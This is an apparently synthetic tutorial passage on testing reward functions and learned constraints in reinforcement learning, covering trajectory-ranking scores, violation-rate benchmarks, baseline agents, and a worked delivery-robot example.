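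Another option is to ask a person to rank a few trajectories and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied a very simple version of this test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them scored driving into a collision higher than leaving the car parked. The test only required adding up the rewards for two trajectories.

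Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q counts those they rank in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts those tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

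In their example, a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. This score understates the importance of the one disagreement, which is about whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash.

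Unlike the distances, a ranking can express a ban without a number. An owner who has banned the garden would rank the road first, staying at home second and the garden last. A penalty of 30 scores 1 against this ranking, and a penalty of 1 scores −0.33. A penalty of 3 scores 0.33 because it places the garden above staying at home. The broad penalty that keeps the robot at home also scores 0.33, because its only error is to place staying at home above the road. Since different errors can produce the same score, the designer should also check which pairs disagree.

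The trajectories also have to start in the same state, because shaping shifts a trajectory's return by an amount that depends on its starting state and can therefore reverse the order of two trajectories that start in different states. The set has to be varied too, or it will miss errors just as a narrow sample of moves would. Muslimani and colleagues suggest including trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. On a small grid, scores from 12 trajectories chosen this way correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

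In a study on that grid, 11 practitioners choosing between two reward functions picked the one that trained better agents 93% of the time when they saw the score and 65% of the time when they did not. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the score works with an inconsistent human expert.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using one person's preferences between 15 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score. A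 designer who does this needs separate comparisons to check the result, since the model has already fitted the first set.

Harder tasks may need many more comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences to test the score on rewards for a racing game, and found that it predicted which agents people would prefer only once the dataset was large enough. The main experiments had collected at most 40 preferences, probably too few for the score to help.

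Researchers also use rankings when they have a true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, judged learned rewards by how similarly they and the true reward ranked 500 trajectories. The trajectories came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward. They therefore include plenty of clumsy behaviour but may lack behaviour that only a wrong reward would encourage, such as skilfully completing a delivery through the garden. A designer checking a penalty can add three trajectories by hand: one where the agent does the job well but breaks the rule, one where it does the job and obeys the rule, and one where it does nothing.

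## Testing the trained agent

A designer can't tell from reward distances whether an agent will learn the task, so the designer also has to train one and observe its behavior. Papers on constraint inference usually report two numbers about the trained agent, and either can look good even when the agent performs the task badly.

### Violation rate and feasible reward

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of test environments that later papers have reused. Each has a limit that the learner can't see. An expert trained with the limit supplies the demonstrations, and the learner infers a constraint from them. The experimenters then train an agent with the inferred constraint and record its *violation rate* and *feasible reward*. The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the true limit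 at least once. The feasible reward is the task reward it collects before it first breaks that limit.

Five environments limit how far a simulated robot may move in one direction. In one, a cart balancing a pole earns 0.1 per step on the right of its track and up to 1 on the left, but may not go further left than −0.015. The reward reaches 1 at −0.01, so the best place to balance is a strip 0.005 wide. A driving environment uses 3,041 scenes from recordings of German motorways, and the car has to stay below 40 m/s or keep 20 m from other vehicles. Four small grids let researchers see the shape of an inferred constraint.

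The table gives the feasible reward, then the violation rate, for three of the environments. GACL adds the logarithm of a learned safety score to the task reward, so it works much like a fixed penalty.

| Method | Four-legged robot | Two-legged walker | Car keeping its distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 7,210; 0% | 28; 0% | −17.0; 19% |
| Simple classifier | 12,000; 0% | 49; 0% | 3.8; 33% |
| Anwar and colleagues' method | 8,550; 0% | 127; 19% | 2.2; 41% |
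| VICRL | 13,700; 2% | 93; 7% | 4.6; 31% |

On the motorway, GACL had the lowest violation rate and by far the lowest reward. Its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars, but this didn't count as a violation, which meant coming too close to another vehicle. With the four-legged robot, GACL never broke the limit but earned barely half as much reward as VICRL. No method was best in every environment. GACL broke the limit on every run with the cart but did better than the others with a swimming robot.

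Suppose the delivery robot receives its whole reward when it delivers the parcel. A robot that crosses the garden before delivering the parcel and a robot that stays at home then both have a feasible reward of 0, and only the violation rate distinguishes them. A robot that delivers by road and returns through the garden has a feasible reward of 8, the best possible, because it breaks the rule after the delivery. A feasible reward of 4 with no violations could mean that the robot delivers every other parcel, or that it delivers all of them by a route that earns 4.

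The definition of feasible reward also varies. In the text of Liu and colleagues' benchmark paper, it is the reward up to the first violation, as it is for Hugessen and colleagues, but in the captions it is the reward from trajectories with no violation. A robot that alternates between the road and the garden scores 4 by the first definition and 8 by the second, if the average leaves out the garden trips. Under the first definition, if most steps have a negative reward, an agent can raise its feasible reward by breaking the limit early, because later losses aren't counted.

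The violation rate is the same whether an agent exceeds the limit for one step of an episode or for a hundred. *ILCL* therefore also measures how far the agent exceeds the limit in each episode. When its agent had to insert a peg into a tilted hole, it broke the constraint in 63.3% of episodes, but only by very small amounts.

An agent can do well on both measures even when its constraint is badly wrong. On the small grids, three of the four methods in the benchmark produced policies close to the expert's, but in most cases the inferred constraint was larger than the true one. The extra forbidden squares did no harm because the expert's route avoided them.

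### Agents to compare with

A violation rate of 5% or a reward of 300 means little without a comparison, so a full test needs at least four agents. The three that learn should get the same amount of training with the same algorithm.

1. Train an agent on the task reward alone. If it never breaks the limit, the environment can't test the penalty.
2. Train an agent with the true constraint, if the designer knows it. Its task reward is the reference for task loss.
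3. Train an agent with the inferred penalty.
4. Score a policy that does nothing.
5. For each agent, report the share of jobs completed, the task loss, the frequency and size of violations, the length of episodes and how they ended.
6. Change one feature of the job or the environment, retrain, and repeat the comparison.

Each agent needs several training runs, since Hugessen and colleagues found large differences between runs of the same method. It also needs many test episodes, because the true violation rate could still be about 3% even if 100 independent trips contain no violation.

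Results from a maze in Zhang and colleagues' experiments show what the reference agent adds. The first row gives the results for a planner that had the true map of the obstacles. The last column approximates each method's task loss by subtracting its task reward from the planner's. IQ-Learn is an imitation method that learns no explicit constraint.

| Method | Goals reached from 20 starts | Time in unsafe places | Task reward | Task loss |
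|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 19 | 3.2% | −70.2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual KKT | 17.7 | 8.5% | −68.5 | −1.7 |
| ICSDICE | 18.3 | 20.0% | −63.4 | −6.8 |
| IQ-Learn | 5 | 0.1% | −106.5 | 36.3 |

IQ-Learn was almost never unsafe, but it rarely reached the goal. ICSDICE earned the highest reward, and its task loss was negative because it spent time in forbidden places. Even the planner with the true map was unsafe 3.2% of the time, because the controller that followed its routes clipped corners. Without that result, a reader might blame a learned map for violations that the controller would have caused anyway.

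### Changing one thing at a time

To test the penalty, the designer should retrain the agent with it after each change to the environment. Running the old policy in the new environment tests only that policy.

Lindner and colleagues tested their learned limits on grids in the original setting, then with new goals, and then with new dynamics. An imitation method did exactly as well as theirs in the first two tests but became unsafe when the dynamics changed, so the first two tests alone would not have distinguished the methods. The paper also reports how often their method fell back on a default solution, which helps show whether the agent stayed safe while doing the task or only because it didn't attempt it.

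Yue and colleagues' main grid test changes two things at once, so a failure could come from either change. But a penalty can also work under each of two changes alone and fail when they are combined. With a penalty of 3 on the garden, the robot still takes the road if all task rewards rise by 40%, or if the reward for the road falls from 8 to 7.5. If both happen, the garden earns 3.5 more than the road before the penalty, so the robot goes through the garden. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests for this by varying dynamics and goals separately on four simulated robots, then trying the learned reward on combinations it was not trained on.

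Each row of the table gives a change to the delivery job, the result the true constraint requires, and a wrong result that would suggest a particular error. Other errors can sometimes produce the same wrong result, so each row is a guide to where to look first.

| Change | Correct result | Wrong result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every task reward | Road | Garden | The penalty on the garden is too small |
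| Halve every task reward | Road | Stay home | The penalty also covers the road |
| Close the road | Towpath | Stay home | The learner forbade a route because no demonstration used it |
| Start just inside the garden gate | Step back out | Cross the lawn | A large penalty for entering hides a bonus for being inside |
| Turn off the sprinklers | Road | Garden | The penalty is on getting wet, not on the garden |
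| Fit better brakes | Brake later | Brake where the demonstrator did | The penalty includes the demonstrator's stopping distance |
| Give every episode the same length | Same route as before | A different route | The learned term rewards or punishes every step |

The row on brakes follows from Qadri and colleagues' proof. In that test, the designer also has to retrain the agent with the true constraint, because better brakes change the best safe policy.

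Few papers have tested learned constraints this thoroughly. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated Anwar and colleagues' test, which transfers constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a damaged copy and a point-shaped robot. Its method did slightly better than theirs, and both earned much more reward with far fewer violations than two other methods. A second group therefore reproduced the ranking, but the test changed the robot's body and, for the point-shaped robot, its reward too.

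*ILCL* learns rules about order, such as avoiding blue areas until reaching a green one, and applies them in new environments. The peg-insertion task, for example, used holes tilted by up to 10° in training and by 45° or 90° in the test. All but one of the rival methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of episodes. The remaining method often got stuck at its starting point, so it earned little reward.

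The paper also offers a way to tell a bad constraint from a badly trained policy: take only the episodes in which the agent obeyed the *learned* constraint, and measure the share that broke the true one. For one learned constraint from each of the four tasks, the shares were 0%, 1.3%, 11.2% and 18.5%. The 11.2% came from peg insertion, where the overall violation rate was 63.3%, so the policy probably caused most of the violations in that task. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of trials.

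A real robot arm also used one of these constraints to insert a peg at three new angles, after about four hours of practice in each test. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of the field that researchers have tested mostly in simulation, and that work on robust constraints has focused on changes in dynamics and neglected changes in reward.

### Small tasks with known answers

A large benchmark takes a long time to run, and its results do little to explain why an agent failed. *DERAIL* is a set of much smaller tasks, each designed to isolate one fault. The tasks test reward learning and imitation in general, but several of the faults also affect learned penalties.

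Two of the tasks test for a bias towards short or long episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. In one task, every step earns a reward of 1, so the best policy is to keep going. In the other, every step earns −1, so the best policy is to end the episode at once.

The experimenters ran three implementations of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, on this pair of tasks. Two matched the expert on the task where long episodes were best, but did worse than random behaviour on the one where short episodes were best. The third succeeded when short episodes were best and failed when long ones were. Each would have looked like a good imitator if tested only on the task where it succeeded.

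Another task offers a safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise loses 100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, but it is the quickest route when it works. A learner that uses the noisily rational model may wrongly conclude that the reward favours the shortcut, because the model assumes that demonstrators can choose chance outcomes as well as their own actions. The maximum likelihood method for inferring constraints has the same weakness.

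In a third task, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always goes to the best leaf, which is on the right. The learner instead starts on the left branch and must choose between two leaves the expert never visited. The demonstrations don't show which is better, so failure here points to missing data, and a better algorithm using the same demonstrations would not help.

### Training a fresh agent

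Many methods train an agent while they are still learning the reward or penalty. If that agent behaves well, the learned reward or penalty was good enough to guide it through that particular training run. A new agent starts out behaving differently and may reach states where training never corrected the reward or penalty. The adversarial rewards that Gleave and colleagues measured failed in this way.

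McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether learned rewards could train new agents. They learned rewards from simulated preferences between short clips of behaviour, froze each reward, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of collecting clips. When it trained longer between rounds, the original agent performed better, but the new agents performed worse. The clips from the longest training came almost entirely from skilled running, which McKinney and colleagues suspect made the reward a poor guide for a beginner.

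In a simpler environment, the agent earned its reward by staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents spent most of their time there, so the data contained little about the other room. As a result, the learned reward was sometimes highest in a place the agent had hardly visited. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, some earning almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks were less likely to all overestimate the reward in the same place.

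These rewards were learned from preferences, not demonstrations, and the tasks were simple, so the results don't show how often learned penalties fail in this way. The paper also cites an inverse reinforcement learning method whose rewards trained new agents to perform as well as the expert. But the failures were caused by a lack of data from places the first agent avoided, and that lack is at least as likely when a penalty is learned from careful demonstrators.

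Longer training can also expose an error in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects flawed rewards and then trains new agents on them. These agents were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This avoids the problem but doesn't fix it, so a designer should also run at least one test with much longer training.

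### From an odd result to its cause

Suppose a designer tests the delivery robot on 60 ordinary parcels and 40 small ones. A small parcel earns half as much as an ordinary one, whichever route the robot takes. The garden route takes two steps and the road takes four. A neural network supplies the penalty, so the designer can't simply read its rules.

| Agent | Parcels delivered | Average task reward | Task loss | Garden trips | Average steps |
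|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 100 | 8 | −1.6 | 100 | 2 |
| True constraint | 100 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Inferred penalty | 60 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |

The robot never enters the garden. Sorting the episodes by parcel shows that it takes the road with all 60 ordinary parcels and ends the episode at home with all 40 small ones, which explains the odd average of 2.4 steps. A robot that used the garden on 80% of its trips would have the same average.

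The robot with the true constraint delivered everything, so the small parcels can be delivered. To check whether training failed, the designer trains five new agents with the frozen penalty, and all five leave the small parcels at home. The designer then scripts a road trip with a small parcel and scores it with the task reward minus the penalty. The trip scores −1, and staying at home scores 0. The agents have learned to choose the option that scores higher, so the fault is in the penalty. If the trip had scored above 0, the fault would have been in the training.

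The road trip earns 4 before the penalty, so the penalty on it must be 5. That could be 1.25 per step or 5 per trip. When the designer doubles the length of the road without changing its task reward, the penalty stays at 5, so it isn't applied per step. A scripted walk to the front gate and back also has a penalty of 5, which shows that the robot is penalized for being outdoors.

The recorded trips were all with ordinary parcels, so they could not rule out an outdoor penalty of 5.

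Multiplying the whole penalty by 0.2 fixes the failed test but changes the robot's route with the urgent parcel. The penalty for a scripted garden trip falls from 35 to 7, and the penalty on the road falls to 1. The robot now delivers both kinds of parcel by road. But the urgent parcel earns 20 through the garden and 12 by road, so the scores are 13 and 11, and the robot goes through the garden. With the original penalty, it would have taken the road. A designer who reran only the failed test would have missed this change.

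A better repair is to record the owner delivering a small parcel and infer the penalty again. The new log limits the outdoor penalty to 4. The designer should then test a parcel size that is in neither log, such as one worth 3 by road, because a penalty between 3 and 4 would still keep the robot at home with that parcel.

### Too cautious, or facing an impossible job?

Sometimes even an agent given the true constraint does badly, so a poor score doesn't show that a method inferred the wrong constraint. When choosing limits for their motorway environment, Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s. In many scenes the car was already going faster than that at the start, so every policy broke the limit. They also tried requiring a gap of 40 or 60 m, but an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance. They rejected these limits because every method would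 have scored badly under them, whatever it had inferred.

If an agent trained with the true constraint fails, the task may be impossible under that constraint, or the training may have gone wrong. Training another agent to minimise violations, with no task reward, helps to show which. If that agent stays within the limit, the constraint can be obeyed, but it may not be possible to do the task at the same time. One acceptable run by a person or a scripted controller proves that it is possible, while failed runs, however many, don't settle the question.

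When nobody can write down the true constraint, the designer can give the demonstrator the same job and compare the agent's behavior with the demonstrator's. Suppose a flood closes the road and the robot stays at home. If its owner, who gave the demonstrations, takes the towpath, the robot is too cautious. If the owner also stays at home, the robot may be right, although the owner may not know about the towpath.

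A test set should include some impossible jobs. If the flood covers the towpath as well, the robot should stay at home, which has a task loss of 0. A robot that never leaves home gets this job right but the ordinary delivery wrong, and one that delivers no matter what does the opposite. To get both right, a robot must respond to the difference between the two jobs, as with *DERAIL*'s paired tasks.
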